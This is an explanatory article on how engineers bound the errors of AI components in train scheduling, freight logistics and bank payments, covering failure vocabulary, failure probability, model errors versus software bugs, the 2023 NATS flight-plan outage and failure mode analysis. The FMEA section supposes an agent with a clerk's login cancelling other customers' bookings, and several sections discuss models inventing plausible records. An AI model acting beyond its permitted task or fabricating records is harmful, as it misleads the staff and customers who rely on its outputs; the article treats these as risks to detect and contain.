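# Bounding the errors of AI components in train scheduling, logistics and banking

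## The systems, the components and the vocabulary of failure

Bounding the errors of an AI component means setting upper limits on how often its mistakes do damage and how much damage each one can do, then showing with evidence that those limits hold. Railways, freight companies and banks have begun to use components trained on data for work that clerks, dispatchers and hand-written programs used to do, such as assigning trains to platforms, filling in shipment records or preparing payments. Some of the outputs are wrong, and many of the wrong ones look exactly like right ones. Operators rarely manage to remove every mistake, so most of the engineering goes into making mistakes less frequent and less harmful.

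A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In conventional code, a programmer writes the rules and a colleague can check them line by line. *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* (Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the French rail safety authority, explains that people still choose the overall form of a learned component's calculation, but training sets the numbers inside it, and the result depends on those numbers.

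### Mission-critical and safety-critical

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause some other catastrophe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a similar definition and lists train control, braking and automatic train protection among its rail examples. A system is mission-critical if its failure stops the operation, whether or not anyone is in danger, as when trains cannot run because the timetable is missing. *Applying State of the Art Machine Learning to Mission Critical Operations* (2024), by the consultancy Eraneos, describes a large European rail operator where even a minor disruption in the planning systems could delay trains across the whole network.

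The labels apply to individual functions rather than whole companies. A railway's timetable office is mission-critical, while its signalling system is both mission-critical and safety-critical. A bank's payment system is mission-critical, and the harm it can do is financial. The label matters because safety-critical functions carry a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rigorous their development must be. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a road junction and SIL 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft.

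### The layers of the three operations

Months ahead, rail planners give each train a path through the network, which is a sequence of track sections and times, and a platform at each station. On the day, live traffic management takes over. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how the German infrastructure manager divides this work. Train dispatchers watch long corridors and decide which train waits for which. Signal setters handle the safety-related operation of a small area, and the dispatcher usually reaches them by telephone. The interlocking, the equipment that ties signals and points together, sits beneath both roles. It lets a signal clear only when the points ahead lie correctly and no conflicting route is set, regardless of the timetable or the dispatcher's decisions.

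Logistics starts with a booking, which turns a customer's order into a shipment record listing the sender, receiver, goods, weight and dates. Allocation then matches the shipment to a vehicle, a container, a driver and a time slot. Tracking follows the goods through scans and position reports until someone signs for them. Nothing in this chain corresponds to a railway interlocking. The closest equivalent is the physical limits on what can be done, as when a driver arrives at a loading dock and finds nothing to load.

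A bank payment begins with an instruction that specifies who pays whom, how much, from which account and when. In screening, the bank compares the parties with sanctions lists and scores the payment for signs of fraud. In authorisation, it confirms that the payer has the authority and the money, and for large sums it often requires a second person's approval. Settlement discharges the debt between the banks, commonly through accounts at a central bank. After settlement, the payer's bank cannot take the money back itself and has to request its return.

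### Where learned components work in 2025 and 2026

Five kinds of AI component matter in train scheduling, logistics and banking. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as fraudulent and legitimate. A forecaster predicts a quantity, such as an arrival time. Developers usually train both by supervised learning, using past cases paired with the right answer. A learned scheduling policy makes decisions based on current traffic, such as which train goes first. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries decisions, mostly in simulation, and receives a score for the result. A language model first learns to predict the next word in very large collections of text, and after further training it can turn an email into a completed form. An agent is a language model that calls tools and takes actions, such as booking, cancelling or paying, over several steps.

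The use of AI in rail planning varies considerably by country. The Indian Express' *Railways switches to AI-enabled apps to address grievances & crowd management* lists two planning tools among the applications already in use at Indian Railways, one for locomotive links and one for crew links (a link is the sequence of trains that one locomotive or crew works). Britain is at the trial stage. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) names automated timetable generation and network operations among the "pathfinder" projects that GBRX, the technology body for Britain's railway, supports in real operational settings. The word "AI" in such announcements needs care, because much sophisticated timetable software does not learn from data. Avanti West Coast, a British intercity operator, has begun a one-year trial of a tool that proposes a new timetable once staff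 enter a line closure or a speed restriction. Global Railway Review's *Rail Timetable optimisation for Better Service* describes simulation and optimisation, neither of which requires a learned component.

DB InfraGO's live traffic management is the most instructive case because the company considered letting a learned component make decisions and chose not to. In 2025 its dispatching assistant, ADA-PMB, had six active pilot instances, each covering 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day. The program takes a snapshot of the traffic, works out the routes and speed profiles open to each train, and builds an optimisation model that minimises total delay at passenger and freight stops. A commercial solver then works on the model for up to 60 seconds. The program discards the solver's best plan if it could be more than 10% worse than the optimum. Otherwise it turns the plan into recommendations, which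 a dispatcher accepts or ignores.

This process uses machine learning in only one place. When a train's previous plan no longer fits, a model trained on earlier runs predicts a speed profile and passes it to the solver as a hint. The solver can disregard the hint, and its own constraints still apply. A bad prediction therefore wastes seconds or, at worst, leaves the dispatcher without a recommendation, but it does not put two trains on one track. Zieger and Richta give three reasons for confining the model to this role: a learned method is largely a black box, it is hard to prove that its answer is the best one, and an infrastructure manager has a legal duty not to favour one train company over another.

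Other parts of the Deutsche Bahn group have chosen differently. Zieger and Richta mention that DB Regio, the regional train operator, has tested reinforcement learning on a traffic simulation. According to Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB*, the company piloted an in-house AI tool on the Stuttgart S-Bahn and then extended it to the Rhine-Main and Munich systems. The tool recommends which train should enter a single-track section first. The company says the tool has made up delays of up to eight minutes in Stuttgart, but no outside party seems to have checked that figure. Here too, the dispatcher decides, after playing the recommendation forward on screen like a video. Deutsche Bahn has also used learned forecasts of arrival and departure times in its passenger information since 2018.

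More ambitious systems remain in research. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that generates detailed schedules for both planning and live dispatching. The small literature on platform assignment includes *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) and an earlier reinforcement-learning method for reassigning platforms. Germany runs over 40,000 train journeys a day, and Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System* still describes their planning and dispatching as "largely manual".

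The interlocking remains conventional code, and the standards strongly discourage using AI in it. EN 50716, the European standard for signalling and on-board rail software, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), marks artificial intelligence and machine learning "Not Recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Developers may still use them if they document the justification. The standard makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. A draft amendment will add guidance on uses outside safety functions and on support tools, but the fundamental requirements and recommendations will not change, according to EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026). iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026) lists the amendment for publication in April 2027.

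Learned components are used in safety-related work to detect hazards. 安 (2026), in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作*, reports from a Chinese government briefing that a platform combining video and radar monitors the country's high-speed lines for people and objects on the track. It uses 56,000 cameras, and by April 2026 staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms. That figure excludes intrusions that set off no alarm. Boucault and colleagues identify such missed detections as the weak point of any component that informs a human operator, because they leave the operator with nothing to assess critically.

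Banks have used learned classifiers to score payments for fraud for many years, but agents are newer. PYMNTS's *2025* (2025), a trade-press review of the year, reports agents in exceptions handling (sorting out payments that an automatic process has rejected), invoice matching, collections support and dispute triage. These tasks are close to the movement of money, but mistakes in them are visible and can be reversed. Adoption was limited. In a July 2025 survey of finance chiefs at large companies, about 15% were considering agents and 11% were testing them. Visa has completed controlled transactions that an agent initiated, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe lets agents start payments inside existing payment systems. In that design, the agent acts at the instruction layer, and conventional ledger code still handles settlement.

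The freight projects at Indian Railways deal with the stage before a shipment is booked. Its technology arm has used tax data to map 300 clusters of potential freight traffic and is working on models to help move goods from road to rail. Such a forecast can be badly wrong without corrupting any shipment record. Document reading is a riskier use in logistics, because a language model writes the shipment record itself from a customer's email or a scanned form.

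### Words for going wrong

Dependability engineering has a nearly settled vocabulary for failure. The first five rows of the table use the example of a component that reads invoices and prepares payments.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A flaw in a component, in its design or in its training | The training data held only invoices with the month written first |
| Error | A wrong value or state that the fault produces | The component reads 3/11, meaning 3 November, as 11 March |
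| Failure | An event in which a component does not deliver the service required of it | It hands over a payment with the wrong date |
| Random failure | A failure that arises by chance, as when hardware wears out | An ageing memory chip flips one digit of an amount |
| Systematic failure | A failure that follows from a flaw in design or training and recurs whenever the same conditions recur | The same supplier's invoice gets the wrong date every time it arrives |
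| Demand | One complete request to a component | One payment instruction, or one platform assignment |
| Operational profile | How often each kind of demand occurs in real use | 94% of payments go to a known payee at home |
| Oracle | The procedure that decides whether an output was right | A clerk compares the payment with the signed invoice |

The definition of "error" is not settled. CENELEC defines it as a mistake in the development process, which is closer to the table's definition of a fault. The table's definition of an error is more useful for a running system because it allows for errors that never become failures. If a later step detects the odd date and corrects it, the service does not fail. The terms also apply at each level of a system. When the invoice reader outputs a wrong date, the reader has failed, but the date is so far only an error in the bank's larger system, and the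 bank still has time to catch it.

CENELEC's scheme classes every software fault as systematic, while hardware can also fail at random. A trained model is software, so its faults are classed as systematic too, even though they come from data and cannot be traced to a faulty line of code.

The operational profile does more work than its dull name suggests. Take a payment component with 10,000 demands a day and some invented numbers. Of these, 94% are repeat payments to known payees, and it fails on 1 in 10,000 of them. Another 5.8% go to new domestic payees, with 1 failure in 1,000, and 0.2% go abroad, with 1 failure in 20. The probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the component fails on a demand drawn from its real use, is the sum of each share times its failure rate:

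0.94 × 0.0001 + 0.058 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.000252

That comes to about two and a half failed payments a day. Suppose the bank wins an exporter as a customer, and foreign payments rise to 2% of the total while the share of repeat payments falls by the same amount. The same sum then gives 0.00115, or between eleven and twelve failures a day, even though the component has not changed. A failure rate quoted without its operational profile is therefore close to meaningless.

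### Three recurring errors

The first example is a double-booked platform. A scheduling component gives platform 4 to one train from 08:14 to 08:20 and to another from 08:17 to 08:25. Each assignment is reasonable on its own. Zieger and Richta call the general case a track occupancy conflict, in which two trains are scheduled to use the same section of track at the same time. Normally, the interlocking holds the second train at a signal outside the station, which delays that train and any queuing behind it. The oracle is simple, since a short program can compare the two time intervals, but it needs local knowledge because at some stations two short trains are allowed to share a long platform.

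An invented shipment record is harder to spot. Suppose a customer emails to ask the price of sending twelve pallets to Rotterdam, and a language model turns the question into a confirmed booking, with a collection date and a correctly formatted reference number. Every field is valid, so checking the record alone will not reveal that the consignment doesn't exist. Someone has to ask the customer, check with the warehouse or read the original email. Until then, the allocation layer reserves lorry space for the consignment.

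The misrouted payment is the hardest of the three for an oracle to detect. An invoice shows two account numbers, the supplier's old one and its new one, and the component picks the old one, which now belongs to somebody else. The account exists, its check digits are correct, the payer has the money and the holder is on no sanctions list, so screening and authorisation can both work as designed and still let the payment through to settlement. The payment is wrong only because the payer meant the money for the supplier, and the first sign of the error may be a reminder from the supplier three weeks later.

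## Telling a model error from a software bug

If the payment component received the invoice with two account numbers again the next morning, it would probably pick the wrong account again. This differs from the common view that ordinary software does the same thing every time, while a learned component acts by chance. Serban comes close to that view in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, which calls deep-learning components "fully probabilistic" because their output is a probability distribution over possible answers.

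A fraud classifier might rate a payment 93% likely to be fraudulent. Once training has ended and the numbers inside the model no longer change, the model is frozen. A frozen classifier run under the same conditions calculates the same 93% for the same payment every time, and the rule that turns 93% into a blocked payment is fixed too.

### Where the failure probability comes from

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains how a deterministic component can still have a failure probability. Each possible input to a frozen model has one output, which is either right or wrong and stays that way however often the input returns. Every failure is therefore systematic. Chance enters through the inputs, because nobody knows which one will arrive next, although each arrives with some long-run frequency. Adding up the frequencies of the inputs that the model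 gets wrong gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) × P(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, P(x) is the frequency of x in the operational profile, and w(x) is 1 if the output for x is wrong and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a platform component gives a wrong answer to exactly three of the requests it can receive. The first comes up once in 50,000 requests, the second once in 20,000 and the third once in 400. The component's failure rate is then 0.00002 + 0.00005 + 0.0025 = 0.00257, or about one failure in 389 requests. Correcting the third answer alone would remove 97% of the failures.

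This calculation also applies to components that don't use machine learning. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the same sum for conventional safety software and explains that its failures are uncertain because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs will occur in future operation.

Adams's classic study covered nine large IBM software products. Zhao reports that about a third of the faults Adams observed each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault is found only because many customers run the same product. Across 5,000 installations, it would cause a failure about once a year. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Adams concluded that most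 of the benefit of preventive repair comes from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which users find early in a product's life. A program with hundreds of known bugs can therefore be more reliable than one with two, and a model with many known mistakes can likewise be more reliable than one with few.

For a neural network, "under the same conditions" has to include the same hardware and the same order of operations. In a 2019 exchange among safety engineers, Bruce Hunter argued that the failures of learned components have a deterministic cause in the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin (2019), in *Failure Modes in ML*, questioned this because neural networks perform trillions of calculations on rounded numbers, and he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding. His doubt is fair if it concerns predicting the result. Repeating the result is easier,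 because rounding follows a fixed rule, so the same operations in the same order on the same hardware give the same answer. Changing the order can change the answer, and this happens routinely in the services that run language models.

### Why a language model's answer can change between runs

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Most services then pick one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. An operator can usually reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

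Even then, the output may vary. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digit. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Language models generally use shorter formats, which round more coarsely.

The order of additions changes because a server processes requests from several customers together, and the size of the batch can affect how the hardware splits up long sums. Usually nobody notices. But suppose the two leading candidates for a collection day are "Tuesday" at 41.02% and "Thursday" at 41.01%. A tiny rounding difference can swap them, and the model then builds the rest of the shipment record on the other day. The same email, model and settings can therefore produce different records depending on how many other requests are in the batch.

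A company that runs the model on its own machines can remove all of this variation, though the model will usually run more slowly. A company that rents the model from a provider can't control the batches, and the provider may also replace the model with a newer version. Agents vary further because each action depends on earlier steps and on the current contents of the booking or payment system. Companies need to measure how consistent agents are in practice.

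The formula needs only a small change to account for run-to-run variation. For a language model, w(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If an email leads to a wrong date in 3 runs out of 100, its w is 0.03. Some of the randomness now comes from the component itself, so a single successful test of that email proves very little.

### Why language models invent records

Sampling does not explain the invented booking for twelve pallets to Rotterdam, because a model can invent a booking even at zero temperature, and may invent the same one every time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such inventions to two stages of training.

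The first stage of training a language model teaches it to produce text that resembles its training data. The model's rate of false statements after this stage provably depends on how well it could sort true statements from plausible false ones. If it cannot tell them apart, it will produce some of the false ones, even when the training data contains no errors. The effect is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

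The second stage should correct this, but the tests that developers use to compare models often reward guessing. Most give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted a mark for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 marks, and "I don't know" would score higher. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalties like this, stated in the question.

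Shipment records are full of facts that follow no pattern, such as reference numbers, collection dates and consignee codes. When the customer's email omits the date and the form requires one, a model trained to guess will tend to supply one. This is an inference from the theory, since the proof covers what a model has absorbed from its training text. The proof does not predict how often a model will misread a date that is in the email.

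### A conventional bug: the flight plan of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that passes flight plans to British air traffic controllers stopped working. The official account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator. NATS is the company that runs the country's air traffic control.

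The system had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly and had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It found the entry point and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because a European processing centre had added them to the route and they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, coded DVL. The original plan contained the code DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system accepted the match, which placed the exit from UK airspace long before the entry.

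The primary system treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false information from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same flight plan and disconnected itself too. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. This was a common-cause failure, since both ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system handled about 800 in a busy hour. No safety incident resulted, but the regulator estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers and others. The panel estimated the likely total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS took six hours to restore automatic processing, according to its own investigation.

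The design document required the program to handle duplicate waypoint names. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this requirement when writing the code, and neither its testing nor NATS's caught the omission. The system had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018. NATS found that the plan caused the failure only because six of its attributes coincided.

The cause was hard to find because the system's log showed that something had gone wrong but did not identify the flight plan. The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so every time the engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan again and stopped again. They called the manufacturer after more than four hours. The manufacturer estimated that its engineers then found a solution within 30 minutes. Corrected code was in place within 21 days of the failure.

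### What separates the two kinds of error

A learned component could have failed on that flight plan just as consistently, and two copies of it would have failed together. Model errors and software bugs differ in how people diagnose them, repair them and show that the repair holds.

After the August failure, investigators could compare the code with a specification of what it should do. A learned component has no complete specification. Developers train it on examples because nobody can write the full rule. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, notes that it may not even be clear what the correct prediction would have been. How much developers can specify varies by task. Anyone can write down that two trains may not occupy the same track at once, but nobody can turn "pay the account that the customer meant" into a rule that covers every invoice.

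Frequentis Comsoft could identify the missing logic and add it. When a model produces the wrong platform or account number, a large share of its internal numbers are involved in the calculation, and most of them also contribute to right answers. Serban also points out that deep-learning systems contain very little code of their own to reason about. The engineer can add examples and retrain the model, or write an ordinary rule around it to block the bad output. The second option resembles the temporary filter that the flight plan engineers put in front of the system before the code was ready.

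Bugs can have complicated triggers, but engineers can usually write down a trigger once they find it, as the six attributes show. Model errors tend to be scattered very unevenly over the input space, in many small pockets whose edges follow no stated condition. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical obstacle detector for trains that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs. The developers may not find such a group until somebody thinks to look for it.

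Small changes in wording can move an input from a safe region into one of these pockets. Zhao points out that rephrasing a request without changing the task can alter a language model's behaviour. "Please collect twelve pallets on Thursday" and "12 plts ready thurs, can you pick up" ask for the same thing, but a model may handle only one of them correctly. Conventional programs would hardly do better with the second message, but most would reject it, so the clerk would know that the booking still had to be made.

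For an operator, the most important difference is probably that a model error usually raises no alarm. The flight plan program detected a contradiction in its own result and stopped, which was expensive but impossible to overlook. A model asked for the exit point would more likely have returned a plausible waypoint, and the error would have continued towards the controller's screen. Conventional code can also be wrong without raising an alarm, for instance when a programmer types the wrong tax rate, but with learned components this is the normal case. *Planning for Mistakes* explains that if a program could easily detect a wrong prediction, the prediction would often be unnecessary.

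Fixing a software bug or a model error can introduce new errors. Adams counted design errors introduced by fixes among the costs of maintaining software. But a programmer who changes one function can often show which other parts of the program depend on it and test those, whereas retraining can change all the numbers in a model at once. A retrained model that now reads the troublesome supplier's dates correctly may misread those of a supplier that never caused trouble, and only a new test across the whole range of inputs will reveal this.

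Finally, a frozen component can get worse through drift, which has two forms. In one, the mix of inputs changes, as in the earlier example of the bank that won an exporter as a customer. This affects conventional software too. The flight plan bug would have appeared sooner if more routes had passed two waypoints with the same name. In the other form, the right answer changes. If a station closes half of platform 4 for building work, assignments that were correct in training become wrong, and a component that does not receive the new platform length as an input will keep making them. A hand-written program with the old length in its code has the same weakness, but an engineer can find and change that number.

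### Diagnosing a double-booked platform

In the platform conflict described earlier, one train has platform 4 from 08:14 to 08:20 and another has it from 08:17 to 08:25. A language model in the scheduling tool proposes platforms, and conventional code reads the proposals and writes them to a database. The engineer first confirms that the station does not allow these two trains to share the platform, then tries to recover the exact request, the versions of the model and the code, the settings and the model's unprocessed output. If the tool did not save these, the investigation may end there.

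The saved request may be enough to identify the cause. If it left out the first train because a data feed was late, the model and the code both worked properly on wrong information. Otherwise the engineer has to distinguish between three main hypotheses.

| Test | Bug in the conventional code | Systematic model error | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the saved request many times | Usually the same conflict every time | The same conflict every time | A conflict in some replays |
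| Read the model's unprocessed output | Correct, and the error appears later | Already wrong | Wrong in some replays |
| Shift one train a minute at a time | Conflicts start and stop at a boundary that can be stated | Conflicts come and go without an obvious rule | The share of replays with a conflict rises and falls |
| Repair | Correct the code and test what depends on it | Retrain and retest everything, or add a rule outside the model | Fix the settings, then look for errors that remain |

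Too few replays can miss a model error. If the model produces the conflict in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 replays will show it (0.95 to the power of 20). With 60 replays, the chance falls to about 5%. The replays also have to use the original settings. If the request first ran with sampling, replaying it at zero temperature tests a different set-up.

Reading the model's unprocessed output is often the quickest test. If the model proposed platform 14 for the second train and the code kept only the last digit, the bug is in the code and retraining the model would not fix it. When the unprocessed output is unavailable, the engineer can shift the trains' arrival times and look for a pattern in the errors. Code that compares only arrival times would miss every overlap between trains that arrive at different minutes and catch every pair that arrives together. A model's errors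 might be less regular, with a conflict at 08:17, none at 08:18 and another at 08:19, and they might change when the engineer alters a train number that should be irrelevant.

A race condition is a conventional software bug that can look like run-to-run variation in a model. For example, if two requests arrive at almost the same moment, each may read that platform 4 is free before the other has written its booking. Replaying either request alone gives a correct answer, so it can't rule out the bug. To test for it, the engineer has to send both requests together, with the original timing.

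There may also be two faults, one in the model that proposed an overlap and one in the code that failed to reject it. Correcting only the model would leave the code able to accept another bad proposal.

### May anyone put a probability on a model's errors?

Engineers disagree about whether figures such as "one failure in 389 requests" are legitimate for learned components. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a safety mailing list, Pai (2023) explains that the prevailing aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a rigorous development process instead. He reports that when two standards committees, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, began drafting guidance for machine learning in aircraft, opinion split as it had over conventional software. By his account, the European regulator EASA accepted failure rates for models but not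 for software, which he considered a contradiction. He seems to be right, since a frozen model is also a deterministic program whose failures depend on its inputs.

The case against speaking of the "probability" of a model error is that the word brings in assumptions from hardware. *Planning for Mistakes* compares a model with a steel axle. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can calculate how much a spare one helps. But model mistakes cluster in particular inputs and groups of people, models trained on the same data tend to share them, and an attacker can seek them out. The chapter calls probabilistic reasoning about them "a dangerous path" and advises designers to treat every prediction as possibly wrong, without expecting to know how often they will be.

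Pai replies that the probability describes the stream of inputs, so it can be defined even when mistakes are deterministic and clustered. A defender can deal with the wheelchair example by reporting a separate rate for each group. The critic can answer that this works only for groups somebody thought to separate, and that the dangerous clusters of mistakes are the ones nobody has found. Neither side is right in every case. Random sampling from real use will reveal a cluster that accounts for one input in a hundred, but it will probably miss one that accounts for one in a million.

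The assumption that errors are independent is the harder problem. If a component gets one invoice in ten wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of getting twelve in a row wrong is one in a trillion. If all twelve come from the same supplier and share the layout that causes the errors, the chance is closer to one in ten. Pai concedes that successive camera images are not independent either, but he defends the assumption as a way to set numerical targets and insists that testers then verify the component on realistic, correlated data. The verification therefore doesn't depend on the assumption, but a target for single outputs that does may be much too lenient. Testing the complete function, which his requirements also cover, would expose the problem.

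Pai also accepts that the rate holds only while the mix of inputs stays stable. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, explains why engineers are still tempted to use statistics. They mostly have to treat a trained network as a black box, and the techniques in IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, do not handle them. Statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin calls it controversial for safety-related software.

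A bank that processes 10,000 similar payments a day, with a mix that changes slowly, can justify a failure rate and check it every week. The rate is much harder to justify when fraudsters choose the inputs, because they will adapt to whatever the component gets wrong. Even a well-founded rate doesn't measure the size of the loss. On 27 August 2023, anyone estimating the failure rate of the British flight plan system could have cited over 15 million plans without a delay. The estimate would have been tiny and quite possibly accurate, but it would not have shown that a single plan could stop both systems.

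## Listing what the component can get wrong

Engineers can list the ways a component might fail, and the effects of each failure, before they know how often it will happen. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The analyst lists a single component's failure modes, meaning the particular ways it can fail, and traces the effect of each on the whole operation. Paying the wrong account is one failure mode, and paying the right account twice is another. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes FMEA as a bottom-up analysis that supports a wider study of hazards in the whole system. For the British flight plan system, "one plan stops both computers" would have been worth listing however small its probability.

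### Building the list

An FMEA of a learned component starts with its outputs. An FMEA of a machine usually starts with its parts, such as a valve that can stick open or shut, but a single number inside a model has no failure mode that anyone could name. A payment component might produce an account number, an amount, a date and a reference. Each output needs its own rows, because a wrong date usually does much less damage than a wrong account number.

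An agent's outputs are harder to list because they include every action its login permits. An agent that books freight with a clerk's login can probably also cancel bookings, including those of other customers. Cancelling another customer's shipment therefore belongs on the list, even though nobody would ask the agent to do it. The agent's messages about its own work also belong there, because staff act on them.

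For each output, the analyst asks what happens if it is wrong, missing, late, duplicated or invented. For a payment instruction, the answers might look like this:

| Deviation | Example | Who would probably notice, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The component picks the supplier's old account | The supplier, perhaps weeks later |
| Missing | It reads only one of two invoices attached to an email | The supplier, after the due date |
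| Late | It prepares the payment after the bank's daily cut-off | A payments clerk, the same evening |
| Duplicated | The connection drops before a confirmation arrives, and an agent sends the payment again | Whoever compares the bank statement with the invoices, the next day or at the end of the month |
| Invented | It turns a price quotation into a payment | The purchasing staff, if they match payments to orders |

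Missing outputs are easy to overlook because there is nothing to inspect, so somebody has to keep a separate count of the invoices that arrived. A clerk can find a wrong amount by comparing the payment with the invoice. An invented payment has no invoice, so the clerk will discover it only by looking for the invoice and not finding one.

The last column deserves the most effort. "Staff would notice" is too vague. A good entry names a person or program, the event that would alert them and how long this would take. It should also account for what that person can see. For example, a manager who approves the payment to the supplier's old account sees a familiar name and a valid number, so they may not notice the error.

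The analyst then compares the time to notice with the time left to act. Suppose a language model creates the invented booking for twelve pallets at 10:00 on Monday, and the lorry sets off at 06:00 on Wednesday. The company has 44 hours to prevent the wasted trip. If cancelling it takes four hours of phone calls, somebody has to notice the error within 40 hours. In general, the company can prevent the damage only if:

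time to notice + time to respond < time until the damage becomes permanent

A booking error can still be corrected if the customer notices it in the confirmation on Monday afternoon, but not if it goes unnoticed until a driver finds an empty loading dock on Wednesday.

Analysts new to language models may struggle to think of failure modes, and a published list can help. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen of them into reasoning failures, input and context failures, and system and operational failures. Some would be obvious to any software engineer, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, but others are less obvious. In a long conversation, early instructions can drop out of the limited text that the model receives, without an error message. If a dispatcher types at noon that platform 2 is closed, the model might assign trains to it by evening. A model may also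 settle on one reading of an ambiguous request without asking which the user meant, or produce a correctly formatted output that breaks a business rule. Vinay drew the list from published research rather than a count of incidents in any one industry, so analysts can use it to add rows to the table but not to rank them.

### The three recurring errors in one table

The double-booked platform, the invented shipment and the misrouted payment differ most in when people notice them and what people can still undo by then. The entries below assume no extra checks.

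| Error | Effect | Detectability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 4 goes to two trains at once | One train waits at a signal, and trains behind it may queue | High: the conflict is visible in the schedule, and at the latest when the second train approaches | Complete while the schedule is still a plan; on the day, a dispatcher can change the platform but cannot recover the lost minutes |
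| A price enquiry becomes a confirmed shipment | The company reserves lorry space, may turn away real goods and sends a driver for nothing | Low from the record alone: the customer may notice the confirmation, and otherwise the driver finds no goods | Complete until the lorry leaves; afterwards, the company can delete the record but has paid for the trip |
| A payment goes to the supplier's old account | A stranger holds the money, and the supplier remains unpaid | Low: the first sign may be a reminder three weeks later | Simple before settlement; afterwards, the payer has to ask for the money back and may not get it |

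The platform error shows why one failure mode may need two rows. If a planner finds the conflict two months ahead, fixing it takes a few minutes of office work. In live dispatching, the same conflict can delay several trains before anyone corrects it. The component makes the same mistake in both cases, so an analyst who lists only the component's outputs, and not where they are used, will miss the difference.

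Changing the surrounding process can also alter the table. If the freight company emails every confirmation to the customer and asks for a reply, the customer could detect the invented shipment within hours, without any improvement to the model, but only if they read the email. The payment error has no equally easy remedy, because the supplier who would recognise the mistake doesn't see the instruction before the money moves.

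Many engineers rank the rows by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. With invented scores, the platform conflict might get 3 × 5 × 1 = 15, the false shipment 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 and the misrouted payment 8 × 2 × 9 = 144. The product is convenient for sorting a long list but can mislead. A failure with the maximum severity of 10, a frequency of 1 and a detection score of 4 gets only 40, and so ranks below the false shipment even if it could bankrupt the company. The scores are ranks, so an 8 for severity doesn't mean twice the damage of a 4. The product also leaves out reversibility. For a new learned component, the frequency score is a guess too, and is probably better left blank until somebody has measured the frequency.

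### Harm without a failure

 

An FMEA starts with failures, but a component can do harm without failing. Smith and colleagues judge an output against three limits: how close it must be to count as accurate, how close it must be to meet the requirement, and how far off it can be before the system becomes unsafe. These limits can differ. Suppose an arrival forecast counts as accurate within one minute and meets its requirement within three, but two trains arrive at the same platform only two minutes apart. A forecast that is off by two and a half minutes meets the requirement but can still cause a conflict.

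Even an accurate output can do harm. Smith and colleagues give the example of an automated car that correctly measures its distance from lane markings that no longer apply. Similarly, a payment component might correctly copy an account number from an invoice that the supplier issued before changing banks. A test of reading accuracy would count that output as a success. Smith and colleagues propose listing such cases alongside the failure modes.

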